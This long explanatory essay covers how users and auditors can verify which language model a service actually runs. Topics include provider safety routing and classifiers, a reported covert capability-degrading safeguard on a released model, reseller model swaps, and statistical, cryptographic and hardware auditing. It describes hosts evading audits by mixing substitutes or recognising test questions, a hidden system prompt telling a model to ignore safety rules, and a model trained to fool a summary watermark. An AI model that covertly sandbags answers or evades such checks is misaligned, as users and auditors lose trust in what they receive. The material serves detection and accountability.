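OpenAI also switches models for safety reasons. At the start of September 2025, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said OpenAI was testing a system that chose the model for each message and could switch when the subject became sensitive or emotional. He said ChatGPT would tell users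 which model was active if they asked.

Switching a person in distress to another model may well get them a better answer. But users would think to ask about the switch only if they already suspected it, and some of those affected were paying for access to the model they had picked. OpenAI described this routing for ChatGPT, so it presumably did not affect software that requests a model through an endpoint. It could have affected a frightened tenant who took her eviction notice straight to ChatGPT instead of going to the charity.

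### Safety filters and the Claude Fable 5 case

Some providers screen requests with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a forbidden subject. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's software blocks the request or hands it to a weaker model. A low threshold stops more misuse but also catches more innocent requests. Screening lets the provider sell a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous to release, but people whose innocent requests are caught get worse answers.

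Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards. Three of these were visible from the start and covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train another model). Anthropic's apps sent requests that triggered one of these three to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and showed the user a notice.

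A fourth safeguard covered work on frontier language models, the most capable kind, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing chips for them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original paragraph from the 319-page card. Anthropic wrote there that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable itself less effective, and it named three ways of doing so:

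- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's intermediate calculations to push its answers in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

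Press accounts disagree about what those users received. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately weakened answers from Fable. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this restriction. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) describes an invisible guardrail against distillation.

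The card's original paragraph supports Goldman. Fable itself gave the weakened answers, distillation was one of the subjects with a visible safeguard, and Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the card. Anthropic later replaced the weakened answers with a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes the initial safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" in the card's current version. But Engadget's complaint about documentation has some basis. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the launch-day guide for software developers, lists three kinds of blocked request and omits the hidden safeguard.

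The card disclosed the safeguard, but users could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer. A label saying "Claude Fable 5" would have been correct but would not have helped them find out.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers, whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It also had a commercial interest, since its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts both motives as legitimate but calls the original policy a serious mistake. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy, which was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because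 it has to withstand probing. An invisible one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

Critics of the policy included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "anti-science", and former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". On June 10 Anthropic apologized and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. It kept the restriction but promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that its endpoint would return a reason for each refusal. It revised the card on June 11.

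Anthropic then suspended both models on June 12 for an unrelated reason, US export controls, and restored access on July 1, according to a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes.

### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit. Someone trying to misuse a model learns from each notice roughly where the boundary lies, so a visible filter needs a wide margin and catches more people doing ordinary work. Anthropic warned that its visible version might produce more false positives. A hidden filter could avoid most of these extra false positives.

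The few users it does affect, however, are worse off than if the model had refused, because they cannot correct for a weakness they have not been told about. A researcher who gets a refusal can turn to another tool, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it, or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. Similarly, the tenant would call someone if her assistant refused to discuss her notice, but she might take a deliberately vague answer to mean that the law was vague.

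Secrecy also removes a check on the filter's mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that the company can make its safeguards more precise. Nobody could have reported a mistake by the hidden safeguard, so the claim of very few false positives rested on Anthropic's own count. The same help page lists frontier model development among the subjects with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That is also Anthropic's own figure, and only a relative one, but it suggests that a visible filter can become more precise.

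On this evidence, the case for telling the user is stronger. A provider can say that it has limited an answer without revealing what triggered the limit. Disclosure would not settle whether a provider should decide alone who counts as a legitimate AI researcher, a question Silicon Canals raises.

### What the notices promise and what testers could not measure

For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic now promises to notify the user whenever the model switches and to label the response with the name of the model that answered. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can turn automatic switching off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check everything in the model's input, including files, web search results and notes from memory, so text the user did not write can trigger a switch.

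Anthropic makes the same promise for Opus 5 and 5.5 in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*: "All fallbacks are transparent". The replacement model depends on the subject of the request. When a request to Opus 5.5 is flagged, it goes to Opus 5 if it concerns biology and to Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity. Neither replacement answers attempts at distillation.

These notices appear in Anthropic's own products, but the tenant uses the charity's website. The charity's software receives either a refusal with a reason or, if the charity has opted in, an answer from the weaker model with a record of the switch. The tenant learns of the switch only if the charity has built its page to show it.

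Fallbacks also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several organizations tried to evaluate Fable 5 in its first days. Artificial Analysis saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of the tasks in its index and published a blended score. Vals AI published two scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

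Neither figure measures how well Fable would have done on the flagged questions, because it did not answer them. Separate pass rates don't measure this either. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that involved Opus 4.8. But the filters determined which tasks went into each group, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks' subjects. Comparing Fable with Mythos 5, which lacks the filters, would settle the question, but outsiders could not do this because Mythos 5 was not available to the public. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because of Anthropic's rule on retaining prompts.

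The testers knew when a switch had happened, though in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they had to search the logs to find out. The original hidden safeguard would have left them no such record. WinBuzzer reports that researchers were concerned the hidden safeguard could distort evaluations, because testers would have attributed the weakened answers to Fable's own limits.

### Faults in the serving software

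Faults in the software around the right model can also make it give bad answers. Nobody gains from this, and the provider may not notice. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The fault became more common after Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers on August 29. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

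The other faults arose on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A wrong setting corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code in some of the answers. The remaining fault was in a compiler, the kind of program Thompson used for his attack, but this fault was accidental. When a model picks its next word, the software first narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. The compiler had turned correct instructions for this step into incorrect ones. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and inspecting only the weights would not have revealed anything wrong.

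A small test would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being affected, a charity that sends 20 test questions has a 15% chance of hitting the fault at least once. Users complained, but their reports conflicted because each fault had different symptoms on different machines. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The company gave no outside evidence for this, but if it were trying to hide deliberate savings, it would have had little reason to publish such a detailed account of its failures.

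Changes to settings can have similar effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 while its model names stayed the same. On March 4, to make responses faster, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A fault introduced on March 26 kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so it no longer had a record of why it had made its decisions. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and later tests found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic admitted that it could not at first reproduce the problems through its own use of the tool or its evaluations.

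### Resellers

A reseller buys access to models and sells it on, often below the official price. It usually runs a gateway, so it can send each request to any model it chooses. Suppose the charity pays a reseller $6 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) for a model that costs the reseller $5. The reseller makes $1, or $5.50 if it sends the same text to a model that costs 50 cents. It can also use the model the charity paid for on most requests and the cheaper one on those that look simple.

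The charity pays for a model it did not get, and the tenant gets a weaker answer. The developer loses a sale, and perhaps some reputation if the charity blames its model for the mistakes. A price far below the developer's own is suspicious but proves little, since a reseller may have a bulk discount. Statistical tests of the answers can expose some of these swaps.

### Labels, metadata and change logs

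Without special tools, a user can look at the model label on the page, but it would reveal a switch only if it names the model that answered rather than the one she selected. The charity can see more because each answer from an endpoint comes with metadata, a short record that includes the model's name and the amount of text processed.

Bricken and colleagues explain how to read this record for Fable 5. Its model field names the model that answered, and a marker in the response shows where one model took over from another. If Anthropic's classifiers stop Fable partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue from the unfinished text, so two models may have written one reply. The marker is sometimes missing. For example, once a conversation has switched, later questions go straight to Opus 4.8, so there is no change to mark. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking the usage record,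 which lists every model that worked on the answer. Software that logs only the model it requested will not record that another model answered.

Change logs and incident reports provide some of the information that labels leave out, but they often come late. Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code problems about seven weeks after the first change, and the tenant may have had to answer her landlord by then. A log may also omit the old text. Anthropic's changelog for the Fable card records that an earlier version described a different safeguard, but readers need a copy such as Willison's to see the original wording.

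| What happened | What a truthful model label shows | Where else it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| The host quantized the weights | The same name, unless the host lists the precision | The host's description of the model |
| A router or filter chose another model | The other model, if the label names the one that answered | A notice, or the metadata |
| The provider secretly weakened the model | The same name | A system card, if the provider discloses it |
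| The serving software was faulty | The same name | An incident report, usually afterwards |
| A reseller swapped the model | The cheaper model, which a dishonest reseller would not show | Possibly nowhere |

The label, the metadata and the change log are all the provider's own statements. They are useful when the provider is honest and the charity reads them. The charity can also ask for a dated version of a model, where the provider offers one, so that an update does not change the assistant without warning. If the charity buys through a reseller, the metadata first passes through the reseller's software, where one line of code can change the model's name.

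## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A dishonest reseller can sell a cheap model under an expensive one's name, but it can't easily make the two write alike. When asked the same question many times, models differ in how often they use certain words, so a tester can compare an endpoint's answers with those from a known copy of the model the host names. This doesn't require the host's consent or knowledge.

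### Why one answer proves nothing

A user might start by asking the assistant which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models such questions 500 times each. The models named only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told models from other companies that they were Meta's Llama, they mostly identified themselves as Llama, so a host can fake the result of this check by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

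One answer to an ordinary question shows little more, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the named model correctly calls the tenant's notice invalid 90% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 80% of the time. A wrong answer is then twice as likely from the substitute. If the charity first put the chance of a swap at 5%, one wrong answer should raise its estimate only to about 10%, and a right answer would hardly change it.

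Even with randomness turned off, a test that required identical text would fail honest hosts. Many endpoints let customers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. Cai and colleagues used this setting to compare several services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 questions, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word, and the rest of the answer can then diverge.

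### How many answers a test needs

The tester has to compare rates, and the number of answers this takes depends on how far apart the rates are. Take a multiple-choice question that the named model answers with "A" 60% of the time and the suspected substitute 50% of the time. The tester chooses a significance level of 5%, which means wrongly flagging an honest host in 5% of tests, and a power of 80%, which means catching the substitute in 80% of tests. The number of answers needed from the endpoint is

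n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the named model's rate and p₁ is the rate at the endpoint if the host is cheating. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.5, the part inside the square brackets is about 13.8, and its square is about 191.

The formula assumes that the tester knows the 60% rate precisely. This is realistic for an open-weight model, because the tester can run a copy thousands of times. A tester who collected equal numbers of reference and endpoint answers would need almost 390 of each.

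A careful cheat would swap the model on only some requests. If a reseller diverts one request in ten, the rate of "A" at the endpoint is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%, or 59%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 1, and because the formula squares the gap, the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers.

| Share of requests diverted | Rate of "A" at the endpoint | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
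| All | 50% | 191 |
| Half | 55% | about 760 |
| One in five | 58% | about 4,700 |
| One in ten | 59% | about 18,900 |

This example takes only one letter from each answer and wastes the rest of the text. Practical tests use much more of it.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of outputs from the endpoint with a sample from a reference copy of the model. In their main experiments, they asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. They collected about ten continuations per passage, 250 in all, each up to 50 tokens long.

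The test compares two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. It averages this count over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of endpoint answers, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. Suppose reference answers match in 12 positions on average, endpoint answers in 14, and mixed pairs in 10. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If only 1% of the shuffles reach 6, the result is hard to explain by chance.

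With these 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). In more than half of trials, it also detected extra training after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It easily caught swaps between unrelated models but had more difficulty with close relatives. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B in only 75% of trials. Real audits usually have to compare characters because commercial endpoints often return only plain text.

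In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both of two commonly accepted precisions. Eleven of the 31 failed, and some gave answers as far from the real model's as a different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to describe these companies now, but they show that a buyer could not assume an endpoint ran the model it named. Gao's coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and its code is public, so a skeptic can repeat the test.

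A failed test shows only that the two sets of answers differ. The host may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or got a setting wrong. The endpoint's answers may also be no worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of the statistical difference and the difference in accuracy.

### Testing with ordinary questions

A host might notice a customer who sends the same passage ten times in a row and switch that customer to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this pattern by sending each question only once. The questions come from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so they look like normal traffic.

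For each of 100 questions, the tester generates 100 answers on their own machine with a reference copy of the model. The tester then uses the copy to score every answer, including the one from the endpoint, by how surprising its tokens are. For each token in an answer, the copy orders all possible tokens at that point from most to least probable, and the tester notes the actual token's position. The score is the average logarithm of these positions. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37.

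If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Over 100 questions, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a different model answers, the ranks tend to cluster, and a standard statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that diverted anything from none to all of their requests, and averaged the test's power (its chance of detecting the diversion) across these cases. An average near 1 means the test usually detected the diversion even when the host diverted few requests. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models, but at most 0.13 for 8-bit copies. It was 0.86 to 0.90 for hosts that secretly used a system prompt to instruct the model to ignore its safety rules. The test can therefore detect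 some hidden instructions, but it can't distinguish them from a change of weights.

Researchers disagree about how easily such tests detect 8-bit compression. Gao and colleagues reported that their test detected it well. Cai and colleagues used the same statistic and found that it usually detected 8-bit copies of smaller models hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a host runs the model at full precision.

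Small differences in formatting can also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, Gao's method flagged it in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. The service omitted a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, Gao's method flagged it in about 21% of trials.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider problem that honest hosts run the same model in many legitimate ways. Its test also scores the endpoint's answers with a local copy, but concentrates on the least likely answers. This suits partial substitution, because when one answer in ten comes from another model, the average score barely moves, but a few answers may contain wording the named model would almost never produce. On real services offering two model families, the test kept false alarms within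 the intended limit on all 26 honest endpoints. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, while the one-letter test above would have needed about 18,900 requests.

### Token probabilities

Some endpoints return the probability the model gave each token, which is much more informative than the text alone. Two models may both write "invalid", but if one gave it a probability of 97% and the other 71%, a tester can see the difference in a single answer. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities can reveal quantization or a minor version change if the tester has a reference copy of the model. The probabilities also vary slightly between chips and software versions, so the tester must allow for small differences.

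The host decides whether to return token probabilities, so it could block a check that relies on them by no longer returning them. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Together AI returned only one, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

### When the host adapts

Cai and colleagues examined how a host that expected tests could evade them. Mixing, in which the host diverts only some requests to a substitute model, was effective against the tests of early 2025. When the host sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, Gao's method detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Mei and colleagues have since shown that a better test can detect smaller shares.

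A host has a more lasting defense if it can recognize the test. Many people check models with published sets of exam questions, and a host can store those questions and send any match to the genuine model. It may not need to do this, because compression often changes the score very little. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. Ordinary questions are harder to recognize, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried their method against a host that knows exactly how it works. Such a host could send the genuine model the questions most likely to reveal a substitute.

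The charity can make its test questions harder for the host to recognize by sending them through the account that carries its real traffic, spreading them over several weeks, and writing them the way tenants write, with invented names and addresses. A weekly test at 5% significance will produce two or three false alarms a year even if the host is honest, so the charity should repeat a failed test before complaining.

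If the failure persists, the charity will want to know how many requests are affected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, a method for auditing gateways using only the text they return. A small pilot first predicts how difficult the audit will be, so the tester can set a budget before sending the rest of the questions. IRIS then estimates what share of requests went to another model and which model that was. A 5% share might come from an overflow server used at busy hours, but a 100% share would be harder to explain innocently.

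### An audit of resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", resellers that don't document where their answers come from and that offer access to closed models in places where the developers don't sell them. The researchers looked through the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. By searching for other code with the same addresses, they identified 17 services that 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

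Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services in depth, testing eight models on each. They relied mainly on LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints most closely matched a model other than the one the service named. Another three matched the named model, but their answers were unusually different from those of the official version.

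To measure the tools' errors, the researchers also set up six endpoints, three running the model they named and three running a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint running the named model in 3% of decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. Gao's method had a similar false alarm rate but missed 18.67% of substitutes. If a 3% false alarm rate also held for the resellers, 24 endpoints running the models they named would produce about one false alarm, so chance is very unlikely to explain eleven flagged endpoints.

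The fingerprints are weaker evidence of which model was running instead. At two resellers, GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But those endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should score far lower. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would seldom save money that way, so the tool may have confused closely related models. The researchers treat a match as support for substitution, not proof, and do not claim to know what the operators intended.

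For the tenant, the most important result is that a service can pass an identity test and still give much worse answers. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with 83.82% through Google's own endpoint. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or reduced the reasoning it does before answering. A charity that tested only the model's identity would have approved these endpoints and then given tenants bad legal advice, so it should also test the endpoint with housing questions that have known answers.

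Across the 24 endpoints, price had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest one. The researchers chose the three resellers for their popularity and range of models and do not extend their findings to the other 14. The charity can infer even less from these findings about an established cloud company that hosts open-weight models under contract.

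### Why closed models are harder to check

Most of these tests compare an endpoint with a copy of the model that the tester controls, but no outsider has a copy of a closed model. Zhang and colleagues instead used the developer's own endpoint as the reference, which is a sensible way to check a reseller but can't be used to check the developer. If OpenAI served a compressed GPT-5 to everyone, the test would find no difference between the official endpoint and an honest reseller, because both would be running the compressed version.

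Outsiders can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones. The tester collects answers today, repeats the questions next month and applies the same statistics to the two sets, as Gao and colleagues propose for their method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method cheap enough to run continuously. It requests a single token of output each time, records the probabilities returned with it, and compares their averages over time. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the endpoint returns probabilities.

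Such monitoring shows that something changed and roughly when, but not whether the new version is better or worse, or whether the developer changed the weights or only the software around them. It also can't reveal anything already in place at the first measurement. The charity would still benefit from learning of an unannounced change, because it could ask why and have an adviser recheck the assistant's answers about eviction.

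### Marked reasoning summaries

A developer that cooperates can give an auditor more evidence. Some models reason at length before answering and show the user only a short summary of that reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called SUMMARK, which uses the summary as a kind of signature.

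Before the service opens, an auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favor those words when it writes summaries. Later, without needing access to the provider's machines, the auditor counts the secret words in a summary and compares the count with what the named model normally produces. If a summary of a given length usually contains 90 of them, with a standard deviation of 7, one with only 62 is four standard deviations too low.

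In tests on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (individual weights), SUMMARK detected on average 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The added pattern had little effect on the answers. It survived deletions and sentence reordering, but translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate on mathematics from about 99.9% to 79%. In the worst case, a cheaper model trained to imitate marked summaries fooled the auditor 62.9% of the time.

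Even a genuine mark shows only that the named model wrote the summary, so a provider could still have a cheaper model write the answer that the tenant reads. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest combining the system with other evidence when an auditor needs to know where the answer came from.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could in principle tie each answer to particular weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is usually a hash of the weights mixed with a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from it, but the provider cannot later pretend to have committed to different ones. A commitment alone doesn't show what runs on the provider's machines, but later evidence can be checked against it.

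A zero-knowledge proof supplies that evidence without revealing the weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to its weights.
2. The user sends a prompt.
3. The provider returns an answer with a proof that the committed weights, run through that architecture, produce this answer to this prompt.
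4. The user's software checks the proof.

The proof system turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations. The provider must show that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations. If it used other weights and got a different answer, the check would almost certainly fail. A user who trusts the mathematics therefore does not have to trust the host or the maker of its chips.

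The main obstacle is the time and computing power needed to produce a proof. Gong and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes up to 15 minutes to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof is only about 200 kilobytes. They also cite zkGPT, which needs about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model far too weak to advise a tenant. Both systems require whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on modern AI chips. A charity's assistant could not make a worried tenant wait 15 minutes for each reply, but a provider can send the answer at once and prove it later if someone asks. A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the model is good, or even as large as the provider advertises, since Gong and colleagues show how to pad a small model so that it passes as a large one.

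### Spot checks

A provider can prove an answer after giving it, so an auditor can ask for proofs of only a few answers. A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often, so a small random sample should expose it. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) build an auditing system on this idea in *IMMACULATE*.

The provider commits to the full-precision version of its model. While answering each question, it records the scores the model gives to candidate tokens and returns a commitment to those scores with the answer. The auditor sends questions like any other customer. After receiving an answer, it reveals who it is and demands a proof. The provider must then recalculate the answer at full precision, keeping the same words, and prove how far the recorded scores were from the recalculated ones.

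Hardware causes small rounding differences even when a service runs the model it names, so the test flags only steps where the distance exceeds a set threshold. This happened at 0.017% of steps for Llama-3-70B at its normal 16-bit precision, 1.7% for an 8-bit version, and 11% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

The number of audits follows from a short calculation. Let α be the share of requests on which the host cheats, d the chance that a proof exposes one such request, and η the chance of escaping detection that the auditor will accept. If honest answers never look suspicious, the auditor needs

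N = ln η ÷ ln(1 − α × d)

audits. With cheating on 10% of requests, a 1% chance of exposing each one, and a 5% chance of escape, N is about 3,000. Guo and colleagues measured detection rates of at least 1.3% for 8-bit versions and at least 42% for smaller models. At 42%, about 70 audits would be enough. The formula also behaves better than the one for comparing rates. If the host cheated on a tenth as many requests, the auditor would need about ten times as many audits instead of a hundred times as many.

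Audits occasionally flag honest answers, so Guo and colleagues suggest allowing up to three flagged answers in 3,000 audits a day. They estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would be flagged, extrapolating from experiments on only a few thousand requests. If a host used an 8-bit version for a tenth of requests, an auditor following this rule would catch it on at least 30% of days and would almost certainly catch it within a month.

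Recording the scores slowed an honest provider's service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. An answer that took 10 seconds would need about 1 to 2.5 hours to prove. Running 3,000 audits would therefore take as much time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. A company that serves a billion requests a day could easily handle this. For a small host with 100,000 requests a day, the audits would take at least 12 times as long as a full day's requests.

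The design also assumes that a cheating host wants to save money, misbehaves on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor from other customers. A host that altered only its answers about eviction would probably fall below 10%, and a random sample of all its traffic would contain few such questions. The design allows for zero-knowledge proofs, but Guo and colleagues tested it with a faster method, running the recalculation inside a protected part of an Intel processor. An auditor who accepts the result is therefore also relying on Intel.

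## Checking the hardware and software that run the model

Guo and colleagues' auditing system used the protected part of an Intel processor, which is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Several companies now run whole language models inside TEEs. A TEE can give outsiders direct evidence of the software a host has loaded, whereas test questions only let them infer from the answers what the host is running.

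### What an ordinary host can do

An ordinary host's staff can read the tenant's question because the processor has to work on decrypted text. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that while a model processes a prompt, the text is unencrypted in the machine's memory, where the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers) can read it. An administrator could copy it from there with a standard debugging tool.

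The same access lets an administrator alter the serving software, for example to save every question or change the system prompt. It also lets the administrator copy the weights, which matters more to the developer than to the tenant. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that spends millions of dollars training a specialized model and licenses it to a customer, who could copy the weights and stop paying. Confidential AI sells protection against this, but the example shows why developers may want TEEs even if they care little about users' privacy.

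### What a TEE protects

Most AI services that use TEEs rely on confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a section of a computer that behaves like a separate computer, and in a confidential one the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host's software never receives. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a small security processor inside AMD's server chips generates a different key for each virtual machine and passes it directly to the circuits that control memory. A host that tries to read the memory gets only encrypted data. The chip also checks which virtual machine each block of memory belongs to, so the host can't quietly put back an old block or move one elsewhere.

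Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode that closes debugging connections and encrypts traffic to and from the main processor. But NVIDIA's H100, which Meta uses, does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. Meta considers both hard to tap because of their speed and, for the memory, the way NVIDIA packages the chip. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

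### Attestation step by step

The tenant cannot see from outside whether a host has switched any of this on. Attestation gives her software evidence that it has. On AMD's chips, as Meta uses them, the process runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, AMD fuses a unique secret into the chip. The security processor combines the secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) to produce a signing key. A chip with older firmware therefore signs with a different key.
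2. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software in its initial memory, including the core of the operating system. This hash is called a measurement. The measured software then checks the hash of each further program before loading it.
3. The user's software sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip signs a report that covers the measurement, the firmware versions, the nonce and a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
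4. The user's software checks the signature against AMD's root key, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with published reference values.
5. If everything matches, the user's software encrypts the question so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.

A developer can use the same procedure to protect its model's weights by giving the host an encrypted file and keeping the key on a separate server. According to NVIDIA, the key reaches the virtual machine only after a verification service has checked the machine's reports. Confidential AI adds that a machine running a different program, or the same program with different settings, gets the encrypted file but no key.

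Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the core of the signed report as

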